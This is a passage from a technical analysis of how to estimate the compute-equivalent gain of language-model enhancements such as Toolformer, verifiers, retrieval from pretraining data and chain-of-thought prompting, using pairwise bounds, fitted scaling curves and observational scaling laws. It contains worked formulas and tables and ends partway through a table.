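If both models were trained on the same number of tokens, the ratio of their training compute equals the ratio of their parameters. This is true for GPT-3, since all eight sizes were trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla models were trained on different numbers of tokens. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists one with 1.4 billion parameters and 314 billion tokens, and another with 70 billion parameters and 1.34 trillion tokens. The larger model has 50 times the parameters but took 214 times the compute.

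Newer families differ in the same way. According to *UberWeb* (2026), the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters both saw 36 trillion tokens, so their compute ratio is the same as their parameter ratio, 2.4. Llama's 1-billion-parameter model saw 9 trillion tokens and its 8-billion-parameter model saw 15 trillion, so their compute ratio is 13, while their parameter ratio is 8. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, N should be the number of active parameters. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its compute by a factor of 31.

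### Toolformer

In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught GPT-J, a plain model, to use a calculator, a calendar, a translator, a Wikipedia search engine and a question-answering system. They had GPT-J propose places in ordinary text where calling a tool might help, kept the calls whose results made the next words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the text with those calls inserted.

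The model card, *GPT-J 6B*, gives 6.05 billion parameters, 402 billion tokens and 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23, so the ratio is about 21. Dividing parameters would have given 29, because GPT-J saw a third more text than GPT-3. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Plain GPT-J | Toolformer | Plain OPT-66B | Plain GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
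| ASDiv (arithmetic) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 |
| DATESET (dates) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| MLQA, questions in Spanish | 15.2 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
| MLQA, questions in German | 16.5 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Davidson and colleagues report a gain of more than 20x on facts, arithmetic and dates. The figures for facts and arithmetic are well supported, since plain GPT-J scored far below GPT-3 and Toolformer scored far above it. On the factual tests, though, Toolformer called the question-answering system for 98% of items. That system is also a language model, and the 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP does not include the compute used to train it.

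The result for dates is weaker than it looks. The calendar clearly helps, but GPT-J outscored GPT-3 on DATESET even without any tools, so the rule above would give "more than 20x" even for an enhancement that did nothing.

The multilingual test has the same problem. Toolformer beat GPT-3 in five of the six languages, mostly because GPT-3 failed to answer in English as instructed. Plain GPT-J beat GPT-3 in all six, and Toolformer improved on GPT-J in only three. Davidson and colleagues sensibly don't use the ratio here and record no significant gain.

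The procedure should also require that the unenhanced small model score below the larger one. Checking this takes one extra score, which most papers report.

### A verifier for school mathematics

For verification, both models come from the GPT-3 family. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the GSM8K benchmark and fine-tuned GPT-3 models on its 7,500 training problems. In the plain condition, the fine-tuned model gave one answer to each test problem. For the enhanced condition, the researchers generated 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the label. At test time, the fine-tuned model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

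With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outscored the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Cobbe and colleagues call this roughly equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues put the gain at more than 26x. The figures differ because of rounding. Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29, but the closest model in the GPT-3 paper has 6.66 billion parameters, which gives 26.

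The small model won only narrowly, so the gain over this baseline is probably not far above the bound. Both models were fine-tuned and had a calculator, so the figure measures the effect of verification alone. It applies only to large training sets, because verification did not help when there were few training problems. The figure is also probably too high, since the largest GPT-3 is undertrained, and it excludes the inference compute used to write and rate 100 solutions.

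### Upper bounds and intervals

A defeat is informative too. If the enhanced model scores below a larger plain one, the larger model's compute was more than enough to match it, so

if P(E) < P(L), then CEG < C(L)/C(E).

By this rule, Davidson and colleagues put the gain for Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers, below 9x on GSM8K. With enough plain models, the two rules give an interval:

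C_1/C(E) < CEG < C_2/C(E),

where C_1 is the compute of the largest plain model that the enhanced model beats, and C_2 that of the smallest plain model that beats it.

On three question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions, Toolformer beat OPT-66B, which took about 7 times its compute, and lost to GPT-3, which took about 21 times. The interval is therefore 7x to 21x. But plain GPT-J was already within two points of OPT-66B on all three, so most of the factor of 7 reflects the difference between GPT-J and OPT. If plain GPT-J was about as good as OPT-66B, the tools added between nothing and a factor of about 3, the step from OPT-66B to GPT-3. This estimate crudely places OPT and GPT-3 on one curve, but it is closer to what the tools contributed than 7x to 21x.

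An undertrained larger model makes both kinds of bound too high. The lower bound may then be false, but the upper bound remains true.

The same enhanced model can give a lower bound on one benchmark and an upper bound on another. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) had small Llama models generate many partial or complete solutions to mathematics problems, which a separate model scored. The 3-billion-parameter Llama beat the 405-billion-parameter one on both of their benchmarks. The larger model has 135 times as many parameters, but by their estimates it took 225 times the compute to train, because it also saw more text. The 1-billion-parameter model took about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP and the largest 3.65 × 10^25, a ratio of roughly 680. On MATH-500, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% to the largest model's 71.4%, so its gain there is nominally more than 680x.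 On problems from the 2024 AIME, it scored 10.0% to the largest model's 23.3%, so its gain there is less than 680x.

### Gaps between model sizes

This method can bound the gain only at ratios of training compute between existing models. The three largest versions of GPT-3 have 6.7, 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the possible results for an enhancement tested on the 6.7-billion-parameter model are less than 2x, between 2x and 26x, and more than 26x. Papers often report only the smallest and largest of the three. The result is then either less than or more than 26x, and a true gain of 3x can't be distinguished from one of 25x.

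Many of the survey's figures are these ratios. Davidson and colleagues report more than 26x both for adding solved examples to the prompt and for using a verifier. The two figures match because both estimates compare the same two sizes of GPT-3, so the techniques may not be equally powerful. The 9x and 67x for chain-of-thought prompting are also ratios of PaLM sizes, and InstructGPT's 130x comes from dividing GPT-3's 175 billion parameters by 1.3 billion.

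The choice of small model also limits how high the bound can go. With PaLM, an enhancement tested at 62 billion parameters can show at most a 9x gain, while the same enhancement tested at 8 billion could show 67x. So a larger bound at a smaller size does not mean that the enhancement helps small models more. In one of the survey's cases, a system that looks up related text as it writes gained more than 8x at 172 million parameters and more than 17x at 425 million, but a constant gain of 20x would fit both results.

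More closely spaced models would give tighter bounds. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess-playing language models at ten sizes from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, each at most about twice as large as the one before. They were studying how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning, but a similar family trained on the same amount of data at each size could locate a gain to within a factor of about two. The largest pretraining runs in that sweep took only 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP. Doing the same for general-purpose models would take far more compute.

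### Noise and the highest bound

The 1-billion-parameter Llama won on MATH-500 by four problems out of 500, or 0.8 percentage points. With scores near 70% on a test this size, chance alone moves each model's score by about two points, so the result could easily have gone the other way.

Keeping the highest bound inflates estimates because a lucky win can raise the bound, while an unlucky loss may not lower it if another pair supports the same bound. Suppose an enhanced model's true accuracy is three percentage points below a larger plain model's, both are around 50%, and the test has 500 questions. If their errors are independent, the enhanced model will score higher about 17% of the time. Across five independent comparisons like this, the chance of at least one false win is about 61%. Pairs on one benchmark share models and questions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but taking the highest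 bound across several benchmarks brings the risk close to that of independent comparisons.

Keeping the highest of several noisy lower bounds tends to give a bound that is too high, and keeping the lowest upper bound tends to give one that is too low. Doing both makes the interval too narrow, and occasionally the lower bound will exceed the upper one. It is better to choose the pairs of models before looking at the scores and count a win only when the margin clearly exceeds the noise.

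Related work on pretraining progress shows how widely estimates from direct comparisons can vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) groups models of similar capability and estimates from each group how fast the compute needed to reach that level fell. The ten estimates run from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, so keeping only the highest would have given a figure about 40 times the median. The researchers consider the method quite unreliable. Shifting the capability range by a fraction of its width changed an estimate from 300x to 10x.

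A median is less sensitive to extreme values, but a median of lower bounds can overstate the typical gain if papers report only their successes. For example, five enhancements might have true gains of 2x, 3x, 4x, 30x and 40x. If each is tested on the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 and compared only with the 175-billion-parameter version, two beat the larger model and three do not. The median of the two successes is "more than 26x", although the median gain across all five is 4x. Including the three failures changes the median to "less than 26x", which is imprecise but correct. Anyone estimating a typical gain should therefore include failed comparisons and treat each result as an interval, instead of using its lower end as the gain.

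## Fitting a curve across model sizes and reading the gain off it

Comparing pairs of models only places the gain somewhere between two ratios of training compute. Scores from several plain models can narrow it down, because a curve fitted through them gives an expected score for amounts of compute that nobody has trained with. If the fitted curve is P = f(C), and an enhanced model with compute C scores p*, the gain is

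CEG = f⁻¹(p*)/C.

Davidson and colleagues recommend this formula when there are plain scores at three or more scales and a simple curve fits them well. The curve must also rise throughout, because if it dips, the same score corresponds to two amounts of compute and the formula has no single answer.

### Two points and a straight line

Some estimates use only two baseline models. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training a verifier, which picks the best of many candidate solutions. The verifier learns whether a whole solution is right under outcome supervision, and whether each step is right under process supervision. The experiments used GPT-4 and smaller models pretrained with roughly 200 times less compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Davidson and colleagues put the outcome-supervised scores at 52% for the small models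 and 72% for the large ones. Process supervision added about 8 points to the small models' score.

If scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, 8 points is 40% of the way along a line that takes 200x to climb 20 points. The gain is therefore

CEG = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8.

Small misreadings can change the result substantially, as with the straight lines fitted to Anthropic's models. Reading 9 points out of 18 would give a result of 14, while reading 7 out of 22 would give 5.

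The verifiers at the two ends of the line differ in their training labels as well as in compute. At the small end, Davidson and colleagues used the stronger of two outcome-supervised baselines from Lightman and colleagues. Its correctness labels came from the large process-supervised verifier. The large outcome-supervised verifier's labels came from automatic checks of the final answer, which also pass solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. With better labels it would probably have scored higher, which would make the line steeper and the gain smaller than 8.

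A straight line always fits two points exactly, so the fit can't show whether a straight line was the right choice. Davidson and colleagues had only two data points when they estimated the gain from LATS, an agent that searches through possible sequences of actions. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, GPT-4 scored 15 points above GPT-3.5, and they assumed it had taken ten times the compute to train. LATS scored 39 points above a simpler agent, which gives a gain of 10^(39/15), or about 400x. They rightly call this estimate very uncertain, since it extends the line to 2.6 times the score difference it was based on.

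### Which curve to fit

The straight line, P = a + m·log₁₀C, is the easiest form to fit and invert because it has only two constants. But it has no upper or lower limit, so with enough compute it predicts scores above 100%. It also does badly on hard tests. For Minerva, the fine-tuned PaLM, Davidson and colleagues fitted straight lines to plain PaLM's scores and got gains of 5x on GSM8K and 1,700x on MATH. Adding a majority vote over many answers raised the MATH gain to 1.2 million x. They describe some of these results as implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line fit is the cause. If plain models have only begun to improve on a test, a line through their scores is nearly flat, and it will overstate the compute needed to reach a higher score if the true curve steepens later.

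An S-shaped curve avoids both problems. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy Q with a power law in its logarithm:

−ln Q = A/C^α, which inverts to C' = (A/(−ln p*))^(1/α).

This form also has only two constants, but accuracy rises slowly from near zero, then faster, and then levels off towards 100%. Plain scores on tests such as ARC-Easy and HellaSwag first curved upwards, whereas an ordinary power law in accuracy would flatten from the start.

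The other common choice is a sigmoid with a floor g and a ceiling u:

P = g + (u − g)/(1 + exp(−k·(log₁₀C − x₀))).

Here x₀ is the point on the log-compute axis where the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and k sets the steepness. Inverting it gives

log₁₀C' = x₀ + (1/k)·ln((p* − g)/(u − p*)).

The floor is the score from guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options. Without it, the curve would treat a model that guesses as one that has learned something. Krajewski and colleagues therefore rescale accuracy to (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random). They estimated the guessing rate from ten tiny models, and when predicting larger models they left out runs that scored less than five points above that rate, because those scores were noisy. The ceiling should usually be below 100%, since many benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions. Its exact value matters a good deal for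 strong models, because as p* approaches the ceiling u, the denominator u − p* approaches zero and the estimated compute grows without limit.

More flexible curves need more data. Krajewski and colleagues also tried a "broken" power law, which has six constants and a bend in the middle. On average it fitted the smaller models more closely than the simple power law did but predicted the larger ones slightly less well. Most model families used for CEG have three to five members, too few to determine six constants.

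One can also predict the score from compute in two steps, first fitting the model's loss (its error in predicting text) against compute and then the score against loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes this as the traditional approach and notes that the constants are specific to each benchmark. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison, the two-step fits missed the scores of larger models by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct power law. They attribute the larger misses to errors in the first step that grow in the second. Calculating CEG would require inverting both fits, so the direct power law looks better for that purpose too.

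### How errors in the score carry over

Let m be the slope of the curve near the enhanced score, in points per tenfold increase in compute. If p* is wrong by a small amount δ, the matching point on the log-compute axis moves by δ/m, so

error in log₁₀CEG ≈ δ/m,

and the gain is wrong by a factor of 10^(δ/m). Suppose the score is off by two points. On a stretch where plain models gain 20 points per tenfold increase, the gain is off by a factor of 1.26. Where they gain only 4 points, it is off by a factor of 3.2.

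The fitted curve has an error of its own. If that error has standard deviation σ_f in points near the enhanced score, and the score itself has standard deviation σ_p, then for independent errors

σ(log₁₀CEG) ≈ √(σ_p² + σ_f²)/m.

A larger benchmark reduces σ_p but not σ_f, which depends on the number of plain models and how well the chosen functional form fits them. The errors are roughly symmetrical on the logarithmic scale, so gains should be averaged with a geometric mean.

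### Retrieval from the pretraining data

Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, used a sigmoid to measure what retrieval adds. They wanted to know how much of a dataset's value pretraining leaves unused, so they let models look up passages from their own pretraining data while answering questions. One small model searched the data for relevant documents and another ranked them. The compute figures below exclude the compute used to train these two models.

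The design is close to the controlled experiment that Davidson and colleagues asked for. Fang and colleagues trained five models to one recipe, with 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, and tested each with and without retrieval. The curve they fitted to the plain MMLU scores is

P = 0.25 + 0.6907/(1 + exp(−0.7968·(log₁₀C − 22.394))).

The curve has a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 94.07%, which comes from earlier work on errors in MMLU. With retrieval, the smallest model scored 60.63%. The inverse formula gives the compute C' at which the curve reaches that score: log₁₀C' = 22.394 + ln(0.3563/0.3344)/0.7968 = 22.474, so C' is 2.98 × 10^22 FLOP. The model had used 5.64 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 5.28x.

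The table gives all five published gains. The last two columns are calculated from the published scores and do not appear in the paper.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Plain score, % | With retrieval, % | Published gain | Straight lines between neighbouring models | Both scores through the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7 | 60.6 | 5.28 | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2 | 69.4 | 7.17 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
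| 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2 | 74.1 | 4.74 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1 | 77.8 | 4.23 | beyond the data | 4.0 |
| 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3 | 81.9 | 2.88 | beyond the data | 4.0 |

Fang and colleagues summarise the published column as a gain of about 5x that shrinks as models grow. They also point to the rise from 5.28 to 7.17 as a sign that retrieval benefits from better base models.

Copied test questions do not explain the result. About 14% of MMLU's questions appear in the datasets, but removing documents that shared long strings of text with the test hardly changed the scores. The larger amount of text available for retrieval does not explain it either, since on MMLU the models did about as well when they searched only a sample the size of their own training data.

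### What the misfit does to the gains

Each published gain is a ratio whose denominator is the compute the model actually used. This works if every plain model lies on the fitted curve, but none lies exactly on it. From smallest to largest, their scores differ from the curve by −2.1, +2.3, +0.5, +0.3 and −1.4 points. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the random choice of questions accounts for only about 0.4 points. The rest must come from differences between training runs or from a curve of the wrong shape.

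A technique that did nothing would leave each model's score unchanged, so its gain should be 1. With this curve and these five models, the method instead gives gains of 0.68, 1.46, 1.10, 1.06 and 0.73. Before retrieval has any effect, the smallest model starts with a penalty of about a third and the second starts with a 46% gain. The reported gain rises between these same two models.

Passing both scores through the curve removes this problem:

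CEG = f⁻¹(p*)/f⁻¹(p),

where p is the plain score. A technique that does nothing now gets a gain of exactly 1. For a sigmoid, log₁₀CEG becomes

(1/k)·[ln((p* − g)/(u − p*)) − ln((p − g)/(u − p))],

so the midpoint x₀ drops out and only the steepness, floor and ceiling matter. The gains are then 7.8, 4.9, 4.3, 4.0 and 4.0. The initial rise disappears, and so does most of the decline among the larger models.

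This version assumes that whatever put a plain model above or below the curve affects its enhanced version in the same way. That is reasonable if one training run turned out well, but less so if the curve has the wrong shape. The misfits suggest that the shape is wrong, since the models at both ends fall below the curve and the three in the middle lie above it.

Joining neighbouring models with straight lines requires no assumption about the curve's overall shape. This gives gains of 3.7x, 6.7x and 5.7x for the first three models, so the gain again rises from the first model to the second. But each figure depends on just two plain scores, so a single odd training run could distort it. All three methods give results within the bounds from comparing pairs of models, which are 3.4x to 12.5x for the smallest model and 3.7x to 9.2x for the next. We can't tell from these data whether the gain rises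 between those two models.

For the two largest models, the retrieval scores are above every plain score, so any estimate of the gain requires extending the curve beyond the data. The published gain of 4.23x implies that a plain model with 7.35 × 10^23 FLOP would score 77.8%. A real plain model with almost exactly that compute scored 76.3%. Taken at face value, the two scores imply a gain of more than 4.2x at this size, which puts the published estimate at the bottom of the possible range.

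The choice of curve matters most here. Refitting the plain scores with a straight line, a sigmoid that levels off at 100%, or Krajewski and colleagues' power law gives the smallest model a gain between 5.1x and 5.5x, close to the published figure. For the largest model, the same three curves give 2.0x, 2.4x and 3.0x.

Leaving out the smallest plain model changes the results even more. A sigmoid with the same floor and ceiling then fits the other four to within half a point, and the remaining gains, calculated in the published way, become 7.0x, 5.6x, 5.9x and 5.1x. The largest model's gain rises from 2.9x to 5.1x, even though the omitted model has less than a hundredth as much compute. Retrieval probably gives a gain of between 4x and 7x on MMLU in this family, but the evidence for a steep decline with size is weak.

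### Different subjects, different curves

Fang and colleagues also fitted a separate curve to each of MMLU's four subject groups. These are the published gains, with training compute in FLOP:

| Subject group | 5.64 × 10^21 | 1.90 × 10^22 | 7.04 × 10^22 | 1.74 × 10^23 | 7.34 × 10^23 | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 6.82 | 10.23 | 5.23 | 5.01 | 3.52 | 5.78 |
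| Humanities | 2.69 | 3.33 | 2.57 | 2.44 | 1.55 | 2.44 |
| Social sciences | 3.42 | 4.42 | 4.07 | 3.43 | 2.22 | 3.42 |
| Other | 9.80 | 13.78 | 8.77 | 7.53 | 6.48 | 8.96 |

The peak at the second model in every row is weaker evidence for the initial rise than it seems, because the rows share the same five plain models and the second one scored above the fitted curve in all four groups. Passing both scores through the curve for science and mathematics changes the first gain from 6.8 to 12.5 and the second from 10.2 to 6.4.

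The differences between groups are more reliable, since they appear at every size. Fang and colleagues had expected retrieval to help most with recalling facts, and were surprised that science and mathematics gained more than the humanities. Part of the difference between groups comes from how fast the baseline models improve with compute. At the smallest size, retrieval added 12.5 points in science and mathematics and 11.4 in the social sciences, but the compute-equivalent gains were 6.8x and 3.4x. At the steepest part of the curve, baseline models improve by about 17 points per tenfold increase in compute in the social sciences, compared with 13 in science and mathematics, so a similar improvement in score replaces less pretraining in the social sciences.

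### The combined gain on Llama

Fang and colleagues then applied the same curves to Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another family. Self-consistency, which takes a majority vote over several answers, gave a gain of 2.10x on its own. Retrieval with reordered results gave 3.56x, and the two together gave 8.14x. Varying the retrieved documents between attempts brought the total to 11.10x, as the MMLU score rose from 71.6% to 82.1%. The researchers describe this as a gain of at least 11x.

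For Llama they passed both scores through the curve, but for their own models they divided by actual compute. The 3.56x for retrieval should therefore be compared with the 4.0x in the last column of the main table, for the model with a similar plain score. The published 4.23x for that model comes from dividing by actual compute.

The two methods give very different answers for an overtrained model like Llama. Training its 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, but its plain score corresponds to only 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP on Fang and colleagues' curve. Dividing by actual compute would lower the gain from 11.1x to 3.1x. The larger figure better fits the definition of CEG, which assumes compute-optimal training.

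Describing the gain as "at least" 11x is still too confident. Fang and colleagues argue that extra pretraining brings smaller returns in a model that has already seen so much text, so a plain Llama would need even more compute to catch up. That is plausible, but the score of 82.1% is almost six points above their best plain model, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the curve. The curve rises about 8 points per tenfold increase in compute in that range, so a one-point error changes the gain by a third. Llama had also been tuned to follow instructions and wrote out its reasoning, while the curve was fitted to models that had only been pretrained. Refitting the curve without the smallest model, as before, raises the gain from 11x to about 19x. Retrieval and voting clearly help Llama a great deal on this test, but the estimated multiplier could be too high or too low.

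### Whether benchmark scores follow a curve at all

This method depends on plain scores rising smoothly with compute. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly after a long flat stretch.

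The 39% figure is a little too pessimistic as a guide to CEG. It comes from a test of whether performance is a straight-line function of a transformed loss, which was chosen for extrapolating from small models to large ones. The test classed sudden S-shaped improvement as irregular because it is hard to extrapolate, but one can still interpolate along an S-shaped curve given enough models on the steep part. No choice of curve will produce a meaningful CEG for tasks where scores fall or show no trend.

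The same task can also show different trends in different studies. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared two studies with ten tasks in common. MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of noise differed greatly. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. A published curve for a benchmark therefore can't replace plotting the scores of the plain models being used.

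Krajewski and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from 130 training runs and twelve popular benchmarks. They fitted curves to models trained with up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about two points for the simple power law, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K. The test conditions were favourable, with one recipe, one data mixture and a fixed 20 tokens per parameter. When they trained on general web text alone, scores on code and mathematics were no better than guessing.

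The two results are compatible because careful work within one model family can give usable curves on many standard tests, even if a benchmark picked at random often won't give one. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of benchmark scores as a challenge, and proposes dropping fixed formulas. Even a two-point error matters for CEG, because it changes the gain by a factor of about 1.8 near the top of Fang and colleagues' curve, where scores rise 8 points per tenfold increase in compute.

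### Fitting the curve in practice

Most of the detailed advice on fitting comes from work on loss, which is smoother than benchmark scores, so it is best treated as a minimum when fitting benchmark scores. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) fitted more than a thousand scaling laws to data from 485 pretrained models. They consider five models a safe number for a fit. Larger models help, but several small ones can be more useful than one large one, because a single unusual training run can distort the fit. Repeating a run with a different random seed changed the loss by up to about 4%. When the budget is too small to repeat runs at every size, they prefer training more sizes over repeating one.

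They also recommend using checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, as extra data points. Leaving out those from the first 10 billion tokens cut the prediction error for some families from over 15% to between 4% and 10%. For CEG this needs care. A checkpoint from halfway through a run has seen half the tokens, so it has a different ratio of tokens to parameters from the finished model and doesn't belong on the same compute-optimal curve. It is safer to fit a formula that separates model size N from data D. Krajewski and colleagues use

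−ln Q = A/N^α + B/D^β,

and report an average error of 1.8 points on runs left out of the fit. Minimising the right-hand side for a fixed budget C = 6ND gives a compute-optimal baseline on which −ln Q falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). This also allows a baseline to be estimated from models that were not themselves compute-optimal, provided that they cover a range of ratios.

Small plain models need more tuning than large ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models from 4 million parameters upwards with many settings for quantities such as the learning rate. They could see no scaling law with 4 settings per size, an imprecise one with 64, and an accurate one only with 256. Good settings were much rarer for small models, so a developer who gives every size the same modest amount of tuning will leave the small ones performing worse than they could. The baseline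 curve is then too steep, which tends to make the calculated gain too small.

The same study found that errors at the ends of the range affect an extrapolated prediction more than errors in the middle. The smallest model in the retrieval study is an example. If there is only enough money to repeat some of the training runs, it makes most sense to repeat those of the smallest and largest plain models, and the smallest is cheap to repeat.

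Few published gains come with an interval. Fang and colleagues give none for their multipliers, and Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of calibrated intervals among their limitations. A common way to construct an interval is to bootstrap, which means randomly drawing a new sample of benchmark questions, with repeats allowed, recalculating everything, and repeating this many times. Each sample should use the same questions for all models, since some questions are hard for all of them. On a large test, the bootstrap captures only a small part of the uncertainty. For the largest model in the retrieval study, the random choice of questions changes the gain by about 12%, while the choice of curve, the treatment of the plain score and the removal of one small model together move it between 2.0x and 5.1x.

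The interval should therefore also cover the estimates from refitting with each plain model left out in turn and with each plausible form of curve. This gives a range of estimates rather than a formal confidence interval, and its width depends on which curves the analyst considers plausible. The analyst should also report the plain scores, the floor and ceiling, and whether C is the actual compute or the compute read off the curve from the plain score, so that a reader can redo the calculation in a few minutes.

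## Pooling many model families when one family is too small

Fang and colleagues could fit a curve because they had trained five models with the same recipe. Most published families have only three to five sizes, often too few for extrapolating to larger scales. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that extrapolating from compute within one family typically takes at least five models. Even then the predictions were unreliable, and those from Qwen1.5 and OPT were each accurate on one task and poor on another.

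Plotting every family's scores against compute on one graph gives more data points, but the families follow different curves. By Ruan and colleagues' count, OPT-66B took 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP to train and Llama-2 7B took 8.4 × 10^22, yet OPT-66B scored 27% on MMLU and Llama-2 7B scored 44%. Microsoft's Phi-2, trained partly on synthetic text, scored 58% with only 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Ruan and colleagues suppose that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into a few general capabilities, and that these capabilities determine the score on any task in the same way for every family. If so, an analyst can plot task scores against capability instead of compute, estimate capability from ordinary benchmark scores, and use any public model without training new ones. Ruan and colleagues call the resulting curves observational scaling laws.

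### From benchmark scores to capabilities

Ruan and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval. This method finds the weighted combinations of benchmarks along which the models differ most. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and explains nearly 80% of the variance. The second gives most weight to mathematics and code, and the third to programming. Together the three explain about 97%. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, had also found that three factors explained most of the variation across 29 models and 27 tasks.

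For a model m in family f, the method rests on three approximations:

B_{i,m} ≈ γ_i · S_m

S_m ≈ θ_f · log₁₀C_m + ν_f

Y_m ≈ (1 − h) + h·σ(β · S_m + α)

In the first equation, B_{i,m} is the model's score on benchmark i minus the average score over models, S_m is a list of three numbers that represent the model's capabilities, and γ_i gives the weight of each capability in that benchmark. In the second, C_m is training compute, θ_f is how much each capability increases in the family when compute grows tenfold, and ν_f is the family's starting level for each capability. In the third, Y_m is accuracy on the task of interest, β gives the weight of each capability in that task, α is a constant, 1 − h is the accuracy floor, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

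Only the second line depends on the family. It held well for the first component, which rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within each family (R² above 0.9), and less well for the other two. Similarly, in Zhang and colleagues' larger and newer collection, the top three components explained about 95% of the variance, but only the first rose clearly with compute.

### Equivalent FLOPs

A capability score has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute of one reference family. Let P_m = β · S_m + α be the quantity inside the sigmoid. For models of the reference family, substituting the second approximation gives

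P_m = (β · θ_f)·log₁₀C_m + (β · ν_f + α) = w_f·log₁₀C_m + b_f.

The analyst estimates the slope w_f and the intercept b_f by fitting a straight line through the reference family's models alone. Solving for compute then gives a value for any model m, whatever its family:

log₁₀C̄_{m,f} = (P_m − b_f)/w_f.

C̄_{m,f} is the model's equivalent FLOPs, the training compute the reference family would need to match it on this task. Ruan and colleagues chose Llama-2 as the reference family, which comes in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. With their published weights for GSM8K without chain of thought, Phi-2's 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP is equivalent to about 6 × 10^23 Llama-2 FLOP, and OPT-66B's 7.1 × 10^22 is equivalent to only 2 × 10^22. Part of Phi-2's advantage arises because its total leaves out the compute that other models used to write its training text.

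The calculation of a model's equivalent FLOPs doesn't use the model's own training compute, so the method works even for models whose developers don't disclose it. Some errors in reported training data are also harmless for this reason. Ruan and colleagues list 180 billion training tokens for OPT-66B and Davidson and colleagues list 280 billion, but its equivalent FLOPs are the same either way. But an error in the compute of the three Llama-2 models would affect every figure.

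### Reading a gain off two curves

To measure an enhancement, the analyst fits two curves of target-task score against equivalent FLOPs, one for the plain models and one for the enhanced models. Both fits must use the capabilities S_m measured on the plain models. If the analyst measured them again after the enhancement, some of the improvement would shift the model to the right along the axis instead of widening the gap between the curves. The set of benchmarks that defines the capabilities should also exclude the target benchmark.

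Write x for log₁₀C̄, and let the two fitted lines inside the sigmoid be w₀x + b₀ for plain models and w₁x + b₁ for enhanced ones. If both curves have the same floor, the scores are equal when w₀x′ + b₀ = w₁x + b₁, so

log₁₀CEG = x′ − x = [(w₁ − w₀)·x + b₁ − b₀]/w₀.

With equal slopes the gain is the same at every scale. If the enhanced curve is steeper, the gain grows with compute.

Ruan and colleagues did the fitting for chain-of-thought prompting and self-consistency on GSM8K. The prompts followed Wei and colleagues' design, and self-consistency took a vote over five chains of thought. They report curves and prediction errors, but no compute-equivalent gains, so the gains below are an application of their method. Their published lines, with C̄ in units of 10^21 FLOP and a floor of zero, are

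- plain: 1.09x − 4.77
- chain of thought: 2.04x − 5.53
- chain of thought with self-consistency: 2.19x − 5.74.

All the scores in this table are predictions from those lines, in per cent.

| Llama-2 model | Training compute (FLOP) | Plain | Chain of thought | With self-consistency | Gain, chain of thought | Gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8.4 × 10^22 | 6.5 | 16.7 | 17.9 | 9.5x | 11x |
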